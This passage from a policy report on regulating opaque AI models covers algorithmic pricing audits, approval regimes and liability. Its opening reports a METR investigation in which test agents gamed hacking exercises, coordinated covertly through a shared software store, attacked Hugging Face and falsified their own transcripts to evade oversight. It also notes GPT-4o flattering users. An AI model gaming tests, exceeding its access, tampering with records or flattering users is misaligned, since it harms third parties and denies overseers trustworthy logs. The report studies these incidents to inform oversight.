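Investigators learned far more about the July attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, whose team reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its logs. Such logs show what an attacker did but not why, and early accounts were based on the assumption that the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents that were meant to be isolated discovered they could leave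 messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 of them did so. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags without completing the exercises.

The agents still weren't satisfied, because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown anyone the false belief that led to the attack.

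METR also tested how complete its evidence was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, but that some transcripts had gaps, so they covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board.

More worryingly, agents had learned to falsify their own records. Some replaced part of the software that runs their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsifications. Those METR found were small, obvious trials, such as a command to print "REAL" that returned "SPOOFTEST". But METR could not rule out subtler cases, since successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. An authority that plans to rely on logs should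 therefore require companies to keep them where the model cannot change them.

Three people could not read all the evidence either, since most of the transcripts were extremely long. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These copies made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the copies had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

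METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. One researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. The agreed scope excluded both this possibility and the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR wants future inquiries to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

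Most of what METR established about the agents' motives came from their written reasoning. If newer models solve more problems without writing anything down, as Lindsey reports, investigators of a similar attack may be able to reconstruct the actions but not the motives.

### Checking prices without reading the algorithm

Collusion is harder to prove than a break-in, which a single transcript can establish. No single price proves collusion, and even market data showing that petrol has become more expensive across a city may not show which firm's algorithm is responsible, or whether any is. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in stations'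 pricing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted it.

The OECD note on algorithmic competition reports a growing consensus that authorities need to examine algorithms directly, and adds that the most effective methods often require both the algorithm and its data. It also suggests that authorities look for markets where competitors use the same supplier's pricing software.

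In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a test that uses a seller's records of its prices and sales and doesn't require access to its pricing algorithm. The test measures regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. The auditor takes all the days on which the seller charged a given price, estimates whether another price would have earned more on those days, and repeats this for every price the seller used. If average regret is close to zero, the seller was plausibly just responding to the market.

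Colluding sellers cannot get their regret that low, because each could earn more on a given day by undercutting the others. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, only the prospect of retaliation made a price cut unprofitable. The test excludes future retaliation, so the profit a seller gave up by not undercutting counts as regret.

Suppose a seller pays 1 euro per unit. At a price of 1.90 euros, it sells 30 units a day and makes a profit of 27 euros. On a few days it tried 1.60, sold 60 units and made 36. Its regret on the days it charged 1.90 is therefore 9 euros a day, and a competent, independent pricing program would have moved towards the lower price.

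The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so Hartline and colleagues use whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret smallest. In this example, any cost of 1.30 or more would justify charging 1.90. In a 2025 sequel, they show that a program can exploit this method by setting prices as if its costs were higher than they are. An authority can narrow the range of plausible costs by asking for invoices. If these show that the cost cannot exceed 1.10, the seller's regret is at least 6 euros a day and it fails the audit.

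The test also needs evidence about sales at other prices. A seller that has always charged 1.90 has no data on sales at 1.60. The original method therefore requires a program to try every price occasionally and to record the probability of choosing each one. The sequel relaxes this requirement.

A badly designed program that misses profitable price cuts will fail the test just as a colluding one will, so failing is weak evidence of an agreement between firms. The test is better suited to a rule requiring sellers to use pricing programs that can pass it. An authority could enforce that rule without knowing any program's objective, even if the program were a large language model.

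### Models that anyone can download

These methods assume that somebody keeps records and can hand them over. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can run the model privately, so the developer has no transcripts to search. Users can remove the filters, retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and pass on the altered version. An investigator who finds a harmful output may be unable to tell which of many modified copies produced it.

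Withdrawing a model is also much less effective once its weights are public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones that people had already downloaded.

A withdrawal order can still reduce use, because large websites would stop offering the model and most businesses would stop using it. The order's effect depends partly on the model's size. A compressed model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. A compressed model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes, so most users have to rent computing power from a company, and an authority can give that company orders. Withdrawal is therefore a reasonable remedy for careless use by businesses, but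 a weak one against people who want the model for a crime and have the machines to run it.

Published weights make one part of an investigation easier, because anyone can rerun the exact model and test what changes its behaviour. METR could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

### What real use can show

Despite these weaknesses, monitoring produces evidence that no laboratory test can. Suppose a model causes harm once in 10 million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests before release has about one chance in a thousand of seeing that harm. After release, at 100 million uses a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Real users also ask things that testers never thought of, and some failures appear only when many systems interact. Testing one ExploitGym agent would not have revealed how 1,200 of them would organise themselves.

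Use after release can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. An update to the model had done well in tests before release, including a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. After the release, users quickly noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that none of the tests it used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery.

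This worked because the fault was common and easy to see, and because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. But if the shop's model deceives a buyer about a sofa, the buyer sees nothing odd to report. Learning from use also means that some people are harmed before the fault is found. That may be acceptable for flattery or misstated stock, but not for a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people in a single failure.

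## Rules before release

If a single failure of a model could kill thousands of people, a regulator cannot wait for one to happen and then learn from it. Rules before release are meant to prevent such failures, but they differ widely in what the regulator has to verify, and so in how much protection they give.

### What the regulator has to verify

The table compares the main types of rule, using the shop's customer-service model and a concern that it may deceive buyers.

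| The rule concerns | What a regulator checks | What compliance shows about the shop's model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The data and computing power used in training | Almost nothing |
| Process | Whether the developer assessed risks and kept records | The developer considered deception |
| Disclosure | Whether the required information is complete and true | What the developer knows about deception |
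| Test results | Whether the model passed certain tests | It did not deceive the testers |
| Safety | Whether the model is safe enough to release | It will rarely or never deceive buyers |

Rules about inputs are the easiest to verify. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. An inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold in 29 days. But the same amount of computing could produce an honest model or a deceptive one.

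Compliance with the rules further down the table shows more about a model's behaviour but is harder to verify. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a risk assessment exists, but judging its quality requires much of the knowledge it was supposed to provide. Disclosure has a similar limit, since a developer can truthfully disclose that it does not know why its model does something.

An approval regime, which forbids release until an authority consents, is the only one of these rules that concerns safety itself. But the authority cannot observe safety directly and has to infer it from test results and documents, so its decision is subject to all the weaknesses of testing before release.

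Rules about the software around the model, such as a refund limit, are easy to verify and still guarantee something about behaviour, so lawmakers should prefer them wherever they exist.

### When a rule applies and when somebody checks it

A regulator can check compliance with a rule at a different stage from the one at which the rule applies. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, call the choice of when a rule applies "rule timing" and the choice of when to check compliance "scrutiny timing". They divide a model's life into the stages before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Rules for the middle stage, which they call "ex interim", are still ex ante rules in the usual sense, because they apply before release.

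A law might forbid lenders to use race as an input. An authority could check compliance when it licenses a lender, before any training, or once the model is finished, or only if loan approvals later turn out to be unequal. Article 79 of the AI Act allows the last approach, since it lets authorities examine a system in use for breaches of any of the Act's obligations, including those that applied before training. The rule is easy to check, but a model that complies with it can still discriminate by race, because it can often reconstruct race from a combination of permitted inputs.

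The middle stage barely exists for human decisions. A bank cannot test a loan officer's judgement on 10,000 applicants before she meets the first one, but an examiner can run a trained credit model on any number of applications before its release. Gillis and colleagues see this as the great opportunity in regulating algorithms. At this stage, regulators can take account of what the model learned from the data, which they cannot do when they write a ban beforehand. They can also judge the lender's choice of model, whereas a penalty for defaults may punish the lender for those caused by a recession.

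In the paper's example, a lender chooses between a risky credit model and a conservative one. The training data are promising three times in four, and good times then follow two times in three. Otherwise, the data show that a downturn is certain. When the data are promising, the lender and the regulator both prefer the risky model. When a downturn is certain, the lender still prefers the risky model, but the regulator wants the conservative one. Inspecting the trained model costs the regulator c.

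| Policy | Average benefit to the regulator | Average profit of the lender |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after a bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection of every trained model before release | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty fails because the risky model ends badly one time in three even when the data are promising, so the lender never dares to use it. Inspection removes this fear because a lender who chose reasonably but was unlucky pays nothing. Inspecting only after a bad outcome is cheaper, since a risky model meets a downturn only a quarter of the time. The prospect of an inspection is still enough to make the lender comply from the start.

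The example makes a weaker case for inspection than the table suggests. A milder penalty that only wiped out the lender's profit after a bad outcome would lead to the same choices without inspection. With promising data, the risky model would earn 4 on average and the conservative one 3. If a downturn were certain, they would earn 0 and 1. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such penalties may fail if good times can follow even bad data and the lender cannot pay enough.

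Inspecting only after a bad outcome lets the harm happen first, which may be tolerable for bad loans but not for a weapon. Both inspection policies also assume that the inspector can tell a risky model from a conservative one, which is difficult when the models are opaque.

### Simple models or simple descriptions

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) consider a regulator that cannot understand a lender's whole model. The lender predicts repayment from hundreds of facts about each applicant and wants the smallest average squared error. The regulator would prefer somewhat different predictions, perhaps because it worries more about a downturn. It can understand only a short description of the model, the linear formula in a few variables that comes closest to the model's predictions.

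The regulator can restrict the lender to models as simple as the description, and so control the whole model. Or it can allow any model and specify only what the description must look like. The lender will then comply on the variables in the description and choose the rest of the model to suit itself.

Let f be the lender's ideal model and f* the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that allowing complex models is better for the regulator exactly when

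smallest error in describing (f − f*) < smallest error in describing f*

The disagreement must be easier to describe than the regulator's own ideal model. A regulator that requires simple models loses everything in its ideal model that a short formula cannot express, while one that allows complex models loses only the part of the disagreement that the description leaves out.

For example, suppose a credit score depends on two unrelated facts, each true of half the applicants: whether the applicant has always repaid on time, and whether the applicant has a credit line secured on a home. The lender and the regulator agree that a good repayment record should raise the score by 10 points and a bad one should lower it by 10. They also agree on a further adjustment of 3 points up or down, depending on the combination of the two facts. But the lender wants the credit line to add 4 points and its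 absence to deduct 4, because a credit line is usually a good sign. The regulator wants the credit line to deduct 2 points and its absence to add 2, because it is a bad sign in a downturn.

The regulator can read only one variable. If it restricts the lender to a simple model based on the repayment record, the score lacks the 2 points for the credit line and the 3 for the combination, so the average squared error from the regulator's point of view is 2² + 3² = 13. If it allows any model and checks the repayment record, the lender can add 4 points where the regulator would deduct 2, and the error is 6² = 36. If it allows any model but checks the credit line instead, the error is zero.

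A general-purpose explanation would feature the repayment record because it matters most to the score, but the regulator and the bank do not disagree about it. A regulator should therefore ask for a description of whatever it and the firm are likely to disagree about. The regulator should also choose the explanation method, since a bank that chooses its own explanation can pick a flattering one.

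Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables. With no rule, the lender's model would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Regulating the model through the variables that best summarised it reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and using the variables most closely related to group membership reduced it almost to zero. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

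This is good evidence against requiring simple models in lending, where regulators know what they are worried about. With a large language model, the learned objective may differ from the intended one in a way nobody has thought of, so regulators wouldn't know which description to ask for. According to the theorem, that favours simple models, but the choice also depends on how much is lost by keeping the model simple. A shop may lose little by setting its prices with a small table. But no simple model can answer buyers' questions in ordinary language, so requiring simple models for that task would amount to banning AI from it.

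### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act's bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that under the accompanying code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk must submit a detailed report when they put a model on the market. They must reassess a model that changes materially, but largely decide for themselves which changes are material.

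For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, the EU's AI Act requires relevant and representative training data, risk management and documentation. An authority enforcing these duties mostly has to verify data and documents. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch*.

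The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced models. It provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models are covered and, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), will run classified benchmarks. The review concerns "advanced cyber capabilities" (Burg and Worcester, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, 2026), so the government has to establish what a model can do, which is easier than establishing what it will do. Taking part is voluntary and the order expressly disclaims any licensing regime, according to Davis Wright Tremaine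 (2026), so the government cannot insist on seeing a model.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. The companies are to set up internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all this. The accord creates no legal duties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

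Trump told reporters that the models are very complex and it is very hard for somebody to come and get into them. This is a weak argument for leaving the checks to the companies, because the developers cannot interpret their models either.

The accord requires auditors to verify that controls work, but it does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards.

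Congress is considering three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would require the regulator to verify different things:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would mainly have to recognise a dangerous model when it saw one.
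- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the regulator would have to decide whether each one is safe enough.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That requires a reliable measure of capability. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so courts would have to decide which actions were unintended.

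### The case for approval

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest when harm is irreversible. Fines don't undo deaths, and a developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. The threat of damages also deters a company less when the harm could exceed everything it owns, because it cannot pay more than that.

The other main argument for rules before release is that they put the burden of proof on the company. After the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer in charge, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous. It turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands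 of children abroad, but *Certified Safe* reports only 17 cases in the United States. In 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers and extended its time limit to 180 days.

The burden of proof matters more for opaque models than for most products because the evidence about them is so often inconclusive. An inconclusive result keeps a model off the market if the developer needs approval to release it, but allows the release if the regulator must show that the model is dangerous to block it. The legislature therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough to approve or block a model.

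*Certified Safe* adds practical arguments for approval. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so the regulator would have few to examine. Developers also follow much the same steps in building them, which makes it easier to fit checks into the process.

### The case against approval, and some replies

A certificate can give people more confidence than the evidence justifies. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are unsafe, and that an approval test stops 2 of them and passes 3. If people rely on the approved models no more than they would have without the certificate, the test prevents 40 per cent of the harm. But if the certificate leads them to rely on the models two-thirds more, the 3 unsafe models do as much harm as all 5 would have done without it. If the test also wrongly stops 1 in 20 safe models, it keeps about 5 safe models off the market along with the 2 unsafe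 ones.

A regulator can limit this effect by stating on the certificate what it tested and which uses of the model it approves. Desai recommends that assessors' reports do this, since customers may mistake findings on a narrow set of safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. However, few people buying a sofa will read the certificate for the model the shop uses.

Approval also causes delay. If the FDA's 180 days applied to AI, some models would be out of date by the time they reached the public, and users would have to wait for improvements, including security fixes. A regulator could reduce these delays by exempting small updates or approving a model for limited uses first. Lorica (2026) is generally cautious about new regulation but, in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

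A costly process favours large companies, which can spread the expense over more customers and may help to write the requirements. The usual remedy is to exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power. That spares most small firms, but *Certified Safe* concedes that such a threshold may also cover safe models. It may also miss dangerous ones if better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing power.

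The most serious difficulty is that regulators know less than the firms they regulate. *Certified Safe* models its proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and reports that only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. (A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.) But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

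Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps, because the regulator can refuse approval when it does not understand the evidence. The regulator still needs enough experts to notice what is missing, and Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire them. Private testing firms could do some of the work, but Lorica points to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which gave top grades to many bad securities issued by the banks that paid for the ratings. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the testing firm itself and paying it from a levy on all developers.

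These objections matter more for some models than for others. The delay and expense of approval would probably outweigh the benefit for the shop's model, since a false claim about a sofa does little harm and a court can order compensation. But a long delay could be worthwhile for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, even if the test stops only two unsafe models in five.

### Models that never reach the market

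Rules that apply when a model enters the market do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The agent behind the Medicare breach, for example, was an internal OpenAI model.

Kwon and Casper give several reasons to expect more risk from internal use. Companies often run versions internally that comply with any request, and may give them access to private code or let them start training runs. These systems can also change continuously, so there is no release date at which to check them. Outsiders can't see what is happening, since there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers testing the product. Regulators often can't get the information they need to decide which company to investigate without first investigating.

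Existing and proposed laws differ in how they treat AI systems used only inside a company. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for those built solely for scientific research, and some state laws also mention internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the regulator demand code and weights, but according to Kwon and Casper, its enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system outside the company.

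A legislature could require the check earlier, before training. *Certified Safe* proposes that a developer would need permission to train any model above a threshold of computing power, and that the regulator would monitor the training. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator could verify only the developer's plans, security and forecasts of what the model will be able to do. The developer would need further approval to deploy the finished model, and *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main ways to evade the scheme.

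Another option is to require an evaluation before a company uses a model to help develop the next one. Lorica finds this practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to have the public use a model for three to nine months first, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to the company's research tools and training systems.

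American nuclear regulation takes a different approach by placing government inspectors at plants, where, as Kwon and Casper note, they can see monitoring data in real time. The SAFE AI draft proposes evaluators inside AI companies, who could similarly follow a system as it changed, without waiting for a release. The models would still be opaque to them, but they could at least find out which ones a company was running and what it had allowed those models to do.

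## Enforcement after release

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, does not require officials to understand a model before a company uses it. The company must pay if the model does harm, so it has a reason to act on whatever it knows about the model.

### How liability uses the developer's knowledge

Suppose a developer can spend an amount c on a precaution, such as a better-sealed test environment, that lowers the chance of an accident from p to p′. If the accident would cost other people L, and the developer would have to pay all of it, the precaution is worth buying whenever

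c < (p − p′)L

Society gains from the precaution under the same condition. A regulator would need to know all four numbers to order it, while a court needs only L, and only after the accident. The developer estimates the other three from failed tests, near misses and its engineers' worries, and much of this information would never reach a regulator.

This describes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so the court must also judge its precautions. American courts often use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, which treats a defendant as careless for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The court must then estimate p and p′, and experts may disagree widely about both if the model is opaque.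 Strict liability suits opaque models better because it avoids these estimates. But a developer would then pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit, so it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that whether liability works better than regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

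Liability has an advantage over rules before release when firms know more about the risks than the regulator. An AI developer usually does, since it has the training records and has watched the model fail. Neither knows the model's learned objective, so that gap doesn't remove the developer's advantage. Still, a developer that underestimates the risk by a factor of ten will take too few precautions, even if the regulator's estimate is worse. Liability at least gives the developer a reason to fund research that would improve its estimate. A government may know more where the danger depends on secret information, such as how close a model's answers come to a working weapon.

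The ability to pay matters because damages lose force once the harm exceeds what the firm owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

A firm may also avoid being sued because the victims do not notice the harm or cannot tell who caused it. If an authority learns what happened and whom to pursue in only a third of breaches, as in the earlier chain of five links, even a very rich developer can expect to pay for only about a third of the harm.

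Liability is generally cheaper to administer than approval before release, because courts deal only with the models that do harm, while regulators who approve models must examine all of them. But a lawsuit over an opaque model requires expensive experts, and a buyer who was overcharged 50 euros for a sofa will not hire one.

The shop therefore meets two of the conditions for relying on liability, since it knows its own system and can pay for the harm, but buyers will seldom sue it. A public agency can bring the case instead, as the Australian commission did against Trivago. For a leading developer whose model might cause a catastrophe, the main obstacle is that the damages could be more than it can pay.

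### When a worthwhile precaution does not pay

Suppose an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost $10 billion. The developer has $2 billion in assets, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a court would hold it liable. Society's expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million. The developer's expected loss is 1 per cent × 50 per cent × $2 billion, or $10 million.

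A precaution that costs $30 million would halve the risk. It is worth taking because it would save society $50 million, but it would save the developer only $5 million, so a developer that cares only about money will not take it. The table shows how the developer's saving changes with its assets and its chance of facing liability.

| Developer's assets | Chance of liability | Developer's saving from the precaution |
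|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% | $5 million |
| $2 billion | 100% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 50% | $25 million |
| $10 billion | 100% | $50 million |

Solving either problem alone is not enough here. A developer with $10 billion would take the precaution if its chance of liability exceeded 60 per cent, and a developer certain to face liability would take it if it had more than $6 billion.

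The largest technology companies could pay $10 billion, so for them the main concern in an accident of this size is the chance of being held liable. But if a court valued each death at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion, nearly the world's annual output.

### Insurance and punitive damages

A legislature could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. If the insurance covered the full $10 billion, the developer's small assets would no longer limit what victims could recover. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 1 per cent × 50 per cent × $10 billion, or $50 million, and the precaution would lower it to $25 million. That saving is still less than the precaution's $30 million cost, because insurance does not reduce the developer's chance of escaping suit.

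The premium also falls only if the insurer can tell that the developer took the precaution and that it works. Insurers can inspect a sealed test environment, but they have no better way than a regulator to check that training produced an honest model. They have a stronger incentive to look carefully, since they lose their own money if they are wrong. But they normally set premiums from records of past losses, and there are no such records for catastrophic AI accidents.

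Some risks may be too large for any insurer. Anthropic acknowledged this in its IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a more ordinary kind of loss. Nuclear accidents pose a similar problem. Under a 1957 law, American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but the law caps their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion.

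Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, can make up for cases in which nobody sues. If a firm pays for only a fraction q of the accidents it causes, the court can set total damages at L/q, where L is the loss from the accident. With a 50 per cent chance of liability, the firm would pay double the loss. For an accident that cost $500 million, the developer in the example would owe $1 billion, which it could pay. For the $10 billion accident it would owe $20 billion, but the doubling would have no effect because the developer couldn't pay even the original $10 billion.

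A firm may be unable to pay for a catastrophe it causes, so in 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose the carelessness behind one $10 billion catastrophe causes, on average, 20 minor accidents that each do $10 million of harm. Carelessness that creates a 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe then causes an average of 0.2 minor accidents. If courts always caught the firm and added $500 million to the damages for each minor accident, its expected bill would rise by $100 million. This equals society's expected loss from the catastrophe, and the firm could afford to pay the damages.

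The number 20 is the weak point, because a court would have to estimate how many near misses there are for each catastrophe, and nobody has that data for opaque models. American courts might also refuse to award such large sums. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $500 million is 50 times $10 million.

### Proving defect and causation

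The 50 per cent chance of liability in the example represents many difficulties, and opacity makes some of them worse. A person who sues over a defective product usually has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

A product can be defective because it differs from its design, like a cracked bottle. This test hardly applies to a model's behaviour, because all copies of a model have the same weights and nobody wrote a design for its answers. In many American states, a claimant who objects to the design itself must show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. For a leading model, that could mean proving what would have happened under different training, which might take another very expensive training run. Showing that the developer could have added a filter or a refund limit costs much less. Opacity therefore pushes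 claimants towards the ordinary software around a model and the conduct of the people who ran it.

Causation is hard to prove when other things cause the same harm. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice raises the rate of a liver injury among its users from 2 to 3 in 10,000. The advice caused a third of the injuries, but nobody knows which ones. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50 per cent that the advice caused the claimant's injury, so every claimant loses and the developer pays nothing. If the advice raised the rate from 2 to 5 in 10,000, that probability would be 60 per cent, so every claimant would win and the developer would also pay for the two injuries in five that it did not cause.

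Courts can instead divide damages in proportion to the probability, so that the developer would pay the correct total in both cases. California's highest court did something similar in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed claims against several manufacturers according to their market shares. A buyer who does not know which of two suppliers' models gave the false answer faces a similar problem.

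Causes are also sometimes easier to prove with AI models, because an expert can rerun a model with and without the suspected cause. If the shop's model produces a false claim of a shortage in 90 of 100 runs with an instruction to push sales, and in 5 of 100 without it, the instruction very probably caused most of those false claims. The expert can't run this test if the developer has deleted the old version or refuses to hand it over.

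### European liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses these difficulties. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

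Claimants who present enough evidence to make their case plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

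In the earlier example, a presumption that raised the chance of liability from 50 to 70 per cent would lead a developer with $10 billion to take the precaution. The developer may be unable to rebut the presumption, because it cannot explain the model either, so it may pay for some harm it did not cause. This seems easier to justify than leaving the victims to pay, since the developer chose to sell a product it does not understand and can fund research to understand it better.

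Member states can let manufacturers avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might argue that this defence covers every learned objective nobody knows how to detect. The argument would be weak if an ordinary test would have revealed the dangerous behaviour, since the victim is complaining about the behaviour, not the objective that caused it.

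The directive's coverage is narrower than its rules on proof suggest. It compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face cannot claim under it. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination in hiring or purely financial losses, such as paying too much for a sofa. It also applies to products that a manufacturer supplies, so it does little about harm from a model that a developer is still testing.

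In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have eased the burden of proof in cases such as discrimination by a hiring system, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The incidents of 2026 have revived the question. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when large companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

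The Commission has been able to enforce that Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Its powers range from demanding information to imposing fines. About three weeks after gaining them, it asked some developers how they were complying. This is public enforcement, so it does not compensate anyone whose systems an agent has damaged.

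### Three American cases

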